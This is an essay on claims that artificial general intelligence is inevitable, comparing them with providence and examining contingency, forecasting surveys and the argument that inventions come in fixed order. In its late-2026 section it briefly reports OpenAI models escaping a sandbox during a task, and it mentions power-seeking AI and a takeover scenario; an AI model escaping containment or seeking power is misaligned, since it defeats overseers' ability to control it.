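# Inevitability narratives about artificial general intelligence as a substitute for providence

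## The claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone chooses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. Many of those who build AI, fund it or warn about it believe that AGI, or something beyond it, is coming whatever anyone now chooses. People who make this inevitability claim usually also believe that the effects of AGI are still undecided, and that people should work to make them good. Critics reply that the two beliefs together revive an old religious view of history, in which what is coming is fixed and people decide only how they meet it.

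In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", but he also thinks that whether people survive it will depend on their character and determination. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, so people can only hasten it or wait for others to. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that helps people into careers working on AI risk, is more careful, expecting AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040", perhaps much sooner. It wants to make advanced AI "go well rather than catastrophically badly".

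All of them plan around the arrival of AGI and focus on what happens afterward, but they are not equally sure. A forecast that AGI is "likely" leaves room for people to prevent it, and accelerationists who expect an overwhelmingly good result hardly treat the outcome as open. Amodei's essay is the clearest example of believing both that AGI can't be stopped and that its outcome is still open. Near the start, he calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Near the end, he writes that the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable".

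On 25 May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk reasoned similarly in July 2023, saying that AGI looked like it was going to happen and that one could "either be a spectator or a participant" (Fortune, 2023). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, states the premise conditionally: if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. In each case, the forecast shifts the question from whether anyone should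 build AGI to who should build it.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop its development forever. A great upside is a reason to want AGI, but the claim that stopping is impossible also needs a premise about how people behave when the potential gain is large, which the statement omits.

### What the terms cover

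The claim that AGI is inevitable is bolder under some definitions of AGI than others. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the term dates from 1997, when it was used to contrast with "expert systems", rule-following programs that each worked in one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", but the institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Amodei instead uses the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will earn $100 billion and still doubt that Amodei's system will ever exist.

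Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word in 2014. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* moves from AGI to superintelligence with a brief argument that AI may pass our level soon after reaching it, because nothing suggests that humans have reached the highest possible degree of intelligence.

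Technological determinism is a much more general view than the claim that AGI is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper objects mainly that this view understates how much institutions, interests and meanings shape a technology's path. A determinist can easily conclude that AGI is inevitable, but the conclusion doesn't require determinism. Amodei argues largely from rivalry, which concerns what people will choose given what they expect others to choose. He argues that if one company holds back, others will build the system nearly as fast, and if the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will carry on.

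The opposite of inevitability is contingency, the degree to which an event depends on earlier circumstances and choices that could have been different. Fatalism is the view that an event will happen whatever anyone does. Someone who accepts the inevitability claim is a fatalist about AGI's arrival but may still believe that people can affect what follows. Charges of general fatalism therefore tend not to fit people like Amodei, who recommends many actions in a long essay.

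### Two questions, and who treats which as settled

The arrival question is whether, and by when, somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. The outcome question is whether things go well or badly after that. A line of arithmetic shows how they fit together:

P(catastrophe from AGI) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival)

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster if it does. The risk is then 8 per cent, and halving either factor would reduce it to 4 per cent. If AGI is inevitable, as the claim holds, the first factor is at or near 100 per cent and no one can change it, so only the second can be reduced. In practice the factors are not independent, because how and how fast AGI arrives affects the danger. OpenAI itself wrote that a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual climb from AGI to much stronger systems,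 is easier to make safe. So even someone who thinks AGI is certain to arrive has a reason to care about when it does.

A short argument on the blog Slate Star Codex shows how easily the first factor can be overlooked. According to the argument, humanity will eventually create human-level AI if it does not blow itself up. Progress will then continue to far-above-human AI, and in time human existence will depend on whether that AI's goals agree with ours. Useful research on those goals is possible now, so people should probably start. The first step treats self-destruction as the only alternative to human-level AI and leaves out the possibility that people could decide not to build it.

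Some organisations hedge when they forecast AGI but not when they describe their plans for it. The research organisation Forethought speaks of the "possibility" of better-than-human AI coming soon, and describes its work as research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent systems. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) calls AGI within a decade "plausible" and sets out to help people with "safely navigating the transition". It is reasonable to plan for something that may not happen, but a reader who sees only the plans will think the forecast is firmer than it is.

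People can worry about AI without believing that AGI is inevitable. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, leaves open whether smarter-than-human AI will arrive but is close to certain about the outcome if it does. It says that if anyone develops such AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". For someone who believes that, nearly all the hope lies in preventing its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, has accordingly called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Evitable, a newer non-profit that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence, has made its core message that AI is not inevitable but "a political choice".

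One can also reject the claim without believing that people can choose whether AGI arrives. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero because, he argued, computers cannot commit themselves to anything in a social world. Another year of AI progress has made that forecast harder to defend. Even if it were right, it would not help those who want people to decide whether to build AGI, since there is no such decision to make if AGI cannot be built.

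### The charge

Providence is the doctrine that God directs history towards an end, working through human actions and often against human intentions. Believers could not change the end, though they could meet it well or badly. Critics say the inevitability claim again gives history a fixed destination, with AGI in place of the last judgement or the kingdom of God, and lets people choose only whether its arrival is a blessing or a disaster. This criticism belongs to a longer debate, in which the German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg disagreed over whether modern ideas of progress are Christian ones with God removed.

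Part of the charge is political rather than theological. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan describes "the manufacture of inevitability", in which executives repeat a speculative scenario until it seems destined, and people who accept it stop asking whether anyone should build AGI at all. The AI Now Institute thinks the "veneer of inevitability" in talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating superintelligence as destiny ranks it above questions of democratic governance. There is some evidence of the effect on legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. An Nvidia executive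 told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same assumption to argue that a pause was not feasible. The study shows that witnesses and senators shared the belief, but it does not show that the senators got it from the witnesses.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds this habit outside companies too, in rival camps that include some critical scholars who regard reform as futile. A critic who thinks the industry is unstoppable dislikes the result but still accepts the premise that AGI is coming whatever anyone chooses.

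Lindsay calls talk of AGI eschatological, meaning that its story resembles religious teaching about the last things, such as the end of history, judgement and salvation. He points to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AGI arrives in both of the two endings. In "Race", superintelligent AI wipes out humanity apart from a few people it keeps as pets. In "Slowdown", safety regulation leads to an AGI that is wonderful in almost every way. The Social Science Research Council has compared AI scenarios with the stages of religious apocalypse, which run from prophecy through tribulation to a crisis of survival and a rescue. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* makes a milder version of the point. It argues that safety advocates and accelerationists disagree about almost everything but share a belief in a coming historic threshold, and it grants that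 the risks are very real.

Some accelerationists hardly contest the comparison with providence. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that presents the growth of intelligence as a consequence of thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous beff writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and is about "having faith" in a process of adaptation. The same notes warn at length against regulation because it slows progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the outcome is already settled.

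The charge applies especially to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists believe advanced AI will determine the prospects of all later generations, bringing either unprecedented prosperity or extinction. To critics, the techno-utopian form of this belief resembles a religious doctrine about the end times. O'Sullivan compares early theoretical writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, brilliant but cut off from the systems people were building. O'Sullivan also complains that effective altruism, the movement closest to longtermism, puts hypothetical future lives ahead of the suffering of people alive today.

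Defenders answer that they deal in probabilities. 80,000 Hours reasons about effects "in expectation", weighting each possible result by its chance of happening, though it does not take such calculations literally. This reasoning does not require AGI to be certain. If the chance of AGI is 30 per cent rather than 100, work that makes AGI safer is worth 30 per cent as much, which is still a very large amount with all future generations at stake. 80,000 Hours also says it would change its strategy if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. Amodei rejects prophecies of both salvation and doom, and says that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

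This seems to me a fair reply to the accusation of prophecy, and it counts against many critics. It is a weaker reply to the political complaint, because expected value applies to both factors in the arithmetic above. A longtermist who works only on the second factor should explain why they think the first is too hard to change.

### Late 2026: from AGI to superintelligence

In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate that one of Anthropic's models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. As of December, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People's ability to control these systems has not kept pace. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment,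 while trying to complete a task people had given them. OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

Such systems could reasonably count as AGI under the looser definitions, but probably not yet under Amodei's. Whether they qualify matters less than it did, because few people now doubt that machines can do a great deal of intellectual work. It may also never be possible to say exactly when AGI arrived. Fortune contrasts the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break when machine intelligence overtakes humanity, with Altman, who sees the change beginning while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

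The dispute is therefore now about superintelligence. Altman said at a summit in India that early forms of it could emerge within a couple of years, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They urged governments to act.

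The heads of the companies have also begun to talk differently about choice. On 12 September, eight months after writing that substantial slowing was untenable, Amodei called on AI firms to slow down (Daily Sabah, *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*, 2026). Later that month, AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported, he and other company heads asked the United Nations to regulate what they were building. A call to slow down is compatible with the inevitability claim, since AGI would still arrive, only later, but a limit on capability is harder to reconcile with it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. If the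 companies can keep such an agreement, then how far AI goes is partly up to them, and Altman's "almost definitely not" of 2015 is no longer a complete answer.

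## What would make the arrival of AGI inevitable rather than likely

Calling AGI inevitable is a different kind of claim from calling it 95 per cent likely. A probability expresses how confident someone is that an event will happen, while calling the event inevitable means that it would still happen if people acted differently. For example, someone can be very confident that a town will hold its market next Saturday even though the council could cancel it.

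The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem captures the difference in *Historical contingency* (1997) by defining an event as contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, the circumstances from which it develops, and necessary to the degree that it is not. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its resting place is highly necessary. A marble released on top of an upturned bowl could end up on any side, depending on tiny differences in where it starts. The laws of physics govern both marbles equally, so necessity in this sense is not the same as having a cause.

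Ben-Menahem also points out that the definition allows for people's actions to make a difference without requiring a solution to the problem of free will, and allows historians to speak of tendencies without supposing that history has a purpose. The second advantage matters for the comparison with providence, because someone could believe that AGI is necessary in Ben-Menahem's sense, as the bottom of the bowl is for the marble, without thinking that anyone or anything intends it.

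"Contingency" needs a definition because people use the word loosely. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counted eight uses, among them chance, free will and unpredictability, and concluded that the word had too many meanings to be useful. One of his examples shows that an outcome can be sensitive to small changes without being random. A hunter with excellent aim fires at a buck, but a breeze moves a branch into the bullet's path and the buck escapes. In principle someone could trace the causes of the breeze and of the branch's growth, so nothing here need be random, but a shot fired a moment earlier would have hit. In the same way, AGI may have powerful causes, such as cheap computing and heavy investment, and still be contingent.

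### The policy test

For the inevitability claim, the initial conditions that matter are the ones people can set. This gives a test. The arrival of AGI by some date T is inevitable only if its probability stays near 1 under every policy that people could feasibly adopt:

P(arrival by T, given the policy) ≈ 1, for every feasible policy

Suppose there are three possible policies on superintelligence, with these invented numbers:

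| Policy | Chance that the world adopts it | Chance of superintelligence by 2035 under it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary regulation | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Verified treaty | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who is asked for a single number has to average over the policies:

(0.60 × 0.90) + (0.35 × 0.85) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.8525

The forecast chance of superintelligence by 2035 is about 85 per cent, but superintelligence by then is not inevitable, because a treaty would reduce its chance to 30 per cent. The forecast is high because the treaty has only a 5 per cent chance. If that rose to 50 per cent, with the other two policies keeping their proportions, the forecast would fall to 59 per cent without any change in the technology.

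The example also shows how a sensible person could believe the inevitability claim. Moving from a race to ordinary regulation lowers the chance of superintelligence by only five percentage points. Someone who has only seen governments choose between those two could easily conclude that nothing makes much difference.

The numbers in the last column have to measure each policy's effect, which means comparing the same world with and without that policy. Governments might sign a treaty only after superintelligence had proved harder to build than expected. Superintelligence would then arrive less often in worlds with a treaty even if the treaty achieved nothing.

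As it stands, the test is also a little unfair to people who are unsure about the technology but sure about the politics. Someone might think there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is technically out of reach before 2035, and that otherwise nobody can stop it. Their probability is then 0.80 under every policy. That isn't near 1, so the claim fails the test, even though this person believes that policy makes no difference. They think superintelligence by 2035 is probably inevitable, which is a coherent view. How much a forecast varies between policies therefore matters more than its size. Theirs doesn't vary at all, while the forecast in the table varies by 60 points.

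### Which policies count as feasible

A defender of the inevitability claim can object that a treaty with a 5 per cent chance isn't a real option. Without the treaty, the remaining probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, which are perhaps close enough to 1.

Historians of science argue over whether science could have developed differently. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing known about the time and place rules it out. Caesar could have stayed on his own side of the Rubicon. A watch would have worked in 49 BC, but he couldn't have worn one because ancient Rome had none. By this standard, whether a verified treaty on AI is a real option depends on whether inspectors could detect forbidden training runs. This is a factual question, and the history of earlier attempts at restraint bears on it.

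Someone who claims AGI is inevitable can't leave out a policy that would prevent it, such as a treaty, merely because people are unlikely to choose it. The claim is that AGI will come whatever people choose. The prediction that AGI will come because nobody will choose the treaty may well be a good forecast, but it makes AGI's arrival depend on choice, so AGI would not be inevitable.

An event can be practically inevitable for each member of a group even if the whole group could prevent it, so whether a policy could stop AGI depends on who is supposed to adopt it. No company can adopt a treaty by itself, and one that stopped work might change the chance of superintelligence by a percentage point or two. When Altman wondered in 2015 whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, he may have been right that no single person could, but it doesn't follow that humanity couldn't stop itself.

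Mykola Bakaiev's master's thesis on historical counterfactuals discusses the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Six assassins were waiting for him, and Gavrilo Princip shot him only after others had failed. Bakaiev calls such an event overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. More backups make the event harder to prevent, but he insists that it still isn't inevitable, since all six assassins could have failed. Cancelling the motorcade would have dealt with all of them, while arresting one would have helped the archduke only a little. Rival AI companies are backups for one another in the same way.

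### How the date changes the answer

In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, a period so long that almost anything will happen in it. Even human extinction is inevitable eventually, because of thermodynamics. He thinks people start from the plausible claim that humans won't be the dominant intelligence a million years from now and wrongly conclude that they should build superintelligence today, which is like arguing that because everyone dies some day, one should die today. He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that people can at least check a claim such as "AGI is 5-inevitable".

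Whether superintelligence looks inevitable depends heavily on n. If the treaty in the table holds the chance of superintelligence to 4 per cent a year, the cumulative chance from the start of 2027 is 31 per cent by the end of 2035, close to the figure in the table, and 95 per cent by the end of 2100. Under a race, a 90 per cent chance by the end of 2035 means about 23 per cent a year, which makes arrival all but certain long before 2100. The treaty therefore lowers the chance by about 60 percentage points by 2035, but by only about five by 2100. A person asked about 2100 could call superintelligence nearly inevitable with some justification.

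Even so, this treaty would lengthen the average wait for superintelligence to 25 years, from four or five under a race. The figure for 2100 assumes that the treaty never improves. If governments could reduce the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the chance of superintelligence by 2100 would be only 52 per cent. OpenAI's statement that society cannot stop AGI forever gives no date, so it could be true even if society were able to stop AGI for a century.

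Borretti denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or superintelligence 10-inevitable. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. They have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and they draw on a small set of researchers who move between companies. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. This is a good argument against the idea that a lone genius will build superintelligence in a basement if nobody else does. But it proves less than he wants, because he also says that China is in the race, and a competitor some way behind the leaders is the kind of backup that Bakaiev describes. A few governments acting together could probably stop so few builders, but stopping only the two leading companies might do little more than change who gets there first.

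The date is only one detail in an event's description, and every added detail makes the event easier to avoid. Ben-Menahem returned to the link between necessity and description in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). Bakaiev's example is the First World War. Many things could have started a war between the European powers early in the twentieth century, but far fewer could have started one on 28 July 1914. Similarly, "AI that can do most office work" is much harder to avoid than "superintelligent agents that pursue goals of their own". An argument that the first is inevitable doesn't show that the second is, though people often call both AGI.

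### Determinism without fatalism

Some people suspect that the policy test is irrelevant, because if the laws of nature determine everything, they also determine which policy people will adopt. Cicero records an old version of this worry, the lazy argument, in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't save you. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

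The third-century BC Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that fate settles some events together. If you are fated to recover because you will call the doctor, it is false that you would recover whether or not you called. Similarly, it is false that Laius would father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman.

Chrysippus was a determinist, so he thought earlier causes fix whatever happens, but the lazy argument leads to fatalism, the view that things happen whatever people do. AGI doesn't fit that view, since somebody has to pay for the computers and run the training. If causes going back to the Big Bang have settled that AGI will arrive, they have also settled that people will decide to build it. People who claim AGI is inevitable already accept this sort of reasoning about its outcome, which they think will be good only if people work to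 make it good. They need a reason why the same reasoning doesn't apply to its arrival.

Bouterse offers a way to state the claim without relying on the lazy argument. He imagines two collections of possible deterministic histories, one in which histories that start out nearly alike drift far apart, and another in which histories that start out quite different converge. Someone who thinks a result was inevitable believes that all or nearly all of the paths open at the time led to roughly that result. So a determinist can consistently say that Franz Ferdinand might have survived and that the First World War might then never have happened. The inevitability claim about AGI is then that the paths converge on it. Supporting that claim requires evidence about those paths, which a general belief in determinism doesn't provide.

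Technological determinism would make AGI inevitable in only one of the three senses of the term that the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished in 1990. This is the "nomological" account, on which the laws of nature allow technology only one course, whatever people value. Bimber thought that it alone deserved the name. On the "normative" account, technology rules a society because its people judge everything by efficiency and no longer ask ethical or political questions, but they could start asking them again. The "unintended consequences" account says only that technology has effects which nobody foresaw or controls, and such effects don't show that anybody had to invent the technology. Accelerationists who say that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed civilization's course come closest to the nomological view, but incentives depend on what people want, so even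 their view is not purely nomological.

Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, sorted technological determinism in 2008 mostly by what people use it for. Managers use it as a justification when they tell staff that new machines leave no alternative to job cuts. Some scholars use it to describe how technology develops, and others use it as a method, starting with the technology and then looking for its social effects. Wyatt's last type, close to Bimber's normative account, is the judgement that technology has escaped political control. Much of the criticism of AI companies amounts to saying that they use determinism as a justification. They often probably do, but a claim used as an excuse can still be true.

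In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe complained that "technological determinism" had become mainly a term of abuse. He treated it as a matter of degree and argued that the degree depends on the scale of analysis. Over a few years, one sees particular people making choices that could have gone otherwise, but over centuries and many societies, economic and military competition tends to favour those that adopt powerful technologies, so the overall course looks much less open. This agrees with the arithmetic about dates, and it means that even good long-run evidence is little help in judging whether people could prevent AGI before 2035.

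*Why do we need social singularity?* builds on Dafoe by adding a weaker form of determinism, in which society influences technology but technical momentum matters more. The paper grants that determinists are right to stress hard physical limits. It also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. On Roland's view people choose twice, since somebody also has to open the door. Those who say that AGI is inevitable but its use is up to us recognise only the choice of whether to walk through.

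### What forecasters assume about the decision to build

Most people who expect AGI argue from forecasts rather than determinism. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish "strong transformationalists", who are certain that AI will transform humanity, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Their strong examples include the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who extends exponential trends in computing into a law of history. Their main weak example is Nick Bostrom, who made the prospect conditional on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts.

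For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. But they told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and didn't say whether an international ban would count as such a disruption. Respondents who thought it would had to leave out the possibility of a ban, while others might have allowed for it, and the answers don't show who did which.

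Respondents could also tick "never". Seven of the 170 did so for the 50 per cent question and 28 for the 90 per cent question. So about one expert in six said there was no year by which they would be 90 per cent sure, even assuming that nothing disrupted science. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the dates, so the well-known figure of 90 per cent by 2075 comes only from people who named a year.

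Fisher and Severini object that the people who answered the survey on human-level AI were unlikely to be representative. Only 31 per cent of those invited responded, and about 68 per cent of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom ran. People who answer such a survey probably take the idea seriously already. Fisher and Severini suspect that Bostrom, who had rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, reintroduced them through respondents who had absorbed them, and so made them seem scientific.

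The results by group only partly support the idea that the choice of respondents brought the date forward. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 among people from the conferences on general AI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers, so the effect may have been about a decade. But participants at one of the conferences, which attracted many philosophers critical of grand claims about AI, still gave 2048. The most-cited researchers gave 2070 for a 90 per cent chance, slightly earlier than the whole sample. Bias in who replied could have affected every group, but even a perfect sample would have been answering a question that contained the same assumption.

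Later surveys kept the assumption. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest of them, which reached 2,778 researchers in October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the same team had found in 2022. AI has advanced quickly since, and respondents today might well give an earlier date. The wording of the questions matters more here than the date. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume undisrupted science and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, they asked when a leading laboratory could automate the task within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to".

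These instructions were reasonable, since AI researchers know more about what machines can do than about what governments will allow. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. But when respondents are told to ignore whether anyone will choose to build something, their answers can't show that choice makes no difference.

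The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2047 to 2116. They don't know why, but one difference they mention is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, doubled the expected wait for machines that can do every task, from 17 to 34 years. The inevitability claim needs a probability close to 1 under every policy, and answers this unstable can't establish that even for a single policy.

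The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) depend on a different condition, that most of its expert panel agree before 2100 that the AI they were asked about exists. Between April and May, the institute asked the panel and a group of superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the condition would be met. If it was, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

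The experts' dates are conditional on AGI arriving at all, which is easy to forget when repeating them. Combining their two answers gives a rough chance of 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the later 2050s. Dates that assume AGI will arrive can't show that its arrival is inevitable, just as the typical age at which married people got married doesn't show whether anyone has to marry.

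Assuming that human-level AI will exist is reasonable when the question is about its consequences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes surveys in 2016 and 2019 on how good or bad the effects of human-level AI would be, assuming it "will at some point exist". Müller and Bostrom had used the same words. Their respondents gave, on average, a 31 per cent chance that the effects would be bad or extremely bad, which is not an estimate of whether human-level AI will exist.

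Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the steps more carefully. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He put a probability of about 65 per cent on such systems being possible and affordable before 2070, and gave a separate probability to there being strong incentives to build them. One reason he gives for doubting the incentives is that jobs such as translation may not require a system that plans. He also counts incentives to build things with properties nobody is seeking. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would pay just as much for tables that don't burn.

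Even if the incentives were certain, the chance of arrival by 2070 couldn't exceed the 65 per cent chance of feasibility. Progress since 2021 is a good reason to raise that figure, but less of a reason to assume that people with a strong incentive will act on it. From the start, Carlsmith expects humans to become able to create such agents "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress", and even then to create them only "if we so choose".

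A conditional forecast can't support the inevitability claim, however high the probability, because it covers only the cases in which its condition holds. Experts could be 99 per cent sure of AGI by 2050 provided nobody prevents it, and consistently believe that governments could prevent it quite easily. In the invented example, assuming that there will be no treaty excludes the one policy that would have made a large difference. The assumption looks harmless because it raises the forecast only from 85 to 88 per cent.

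The surveys don't give the chance of AGI by a given date if governments make a serious, joint attempt to stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute came a little closer in its next round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by asking when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which at least treats restraint as possible. The inevitability claim would also need an estimate of how much such restraint would delay AGI.

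## The argument that inventions come in a fixed order

Some people who think AGI is inevitable rely on the history of technology instead of surveys. In their view, inventions come in an order that nobody chooses, so restraint can delay AGI but can't prevent it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, set out this argument in October 2025. Many people hope to choose between AI agents that take over whole jobs and AI tools that help people do them. Barnett and colleagues think this choice is an illusion, for roughly these reasons:

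1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people could grind lenses, or electric lights before they could generate electricity.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and often several people get there independently.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
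4. People therefore discover the sequence of technologies and don't choose it.
5. AI that replaces workers is far more useful than AI that assists them, so somebody will build it.

They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The comparison illustrates the claim that the destination is fixed, but they also claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. This second claim needs its own evidence, because streams can reach the same valley floor by quite different routes.

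The fifth step also needs separate support. Barnett and colleagues illustrate it with room cleaning. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This may well be right about what customers would buy, but the argument rests on economic incentives and would be just as strong or weak if inventions came in no particular order.

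The economist Robert Heilbroner had made a more cautious version of the argument decades earlier in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), where he held that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He pointed to simultaneous inventions, to the absence of sudden leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700) and to how predictable technology seemed in broad outline. He argued that the stages stay in order because people can't apply knowledge they don't have or build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century.

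Heilbroner claimed only a rough order, and only for societies that want to develop the technology of production. He admitted that this kind of reasoning easily mistakes what came earlier for a cause of what came later. He also thought that the rewards a society offers partly determine where technology advances. For example, manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and then independently in England, but didn't catch on in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in America, largely because the government supported it. Heilbroner expected technological determinism to be a problem only until the public gained much more control over technology, so he evidently didn't think that a fixed order made such control impossible.

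### Simultaneous discovery

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues add the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran about a month apart in 1937.

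Social scientists have collected cases of multiple discovery for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know them in advance. That last point makes it hard to use the argument to forecast AGI. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

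The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the theory of evolution as an example in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He argues that if Charles Darwin had died on the Beagle voyage, people would now celebrate Alfred Wallace as the theory's sole discoverer. Kelly also mentions that both men found the idea of natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Although they reached the idea independently of each other, the society they lived in influenced them both.

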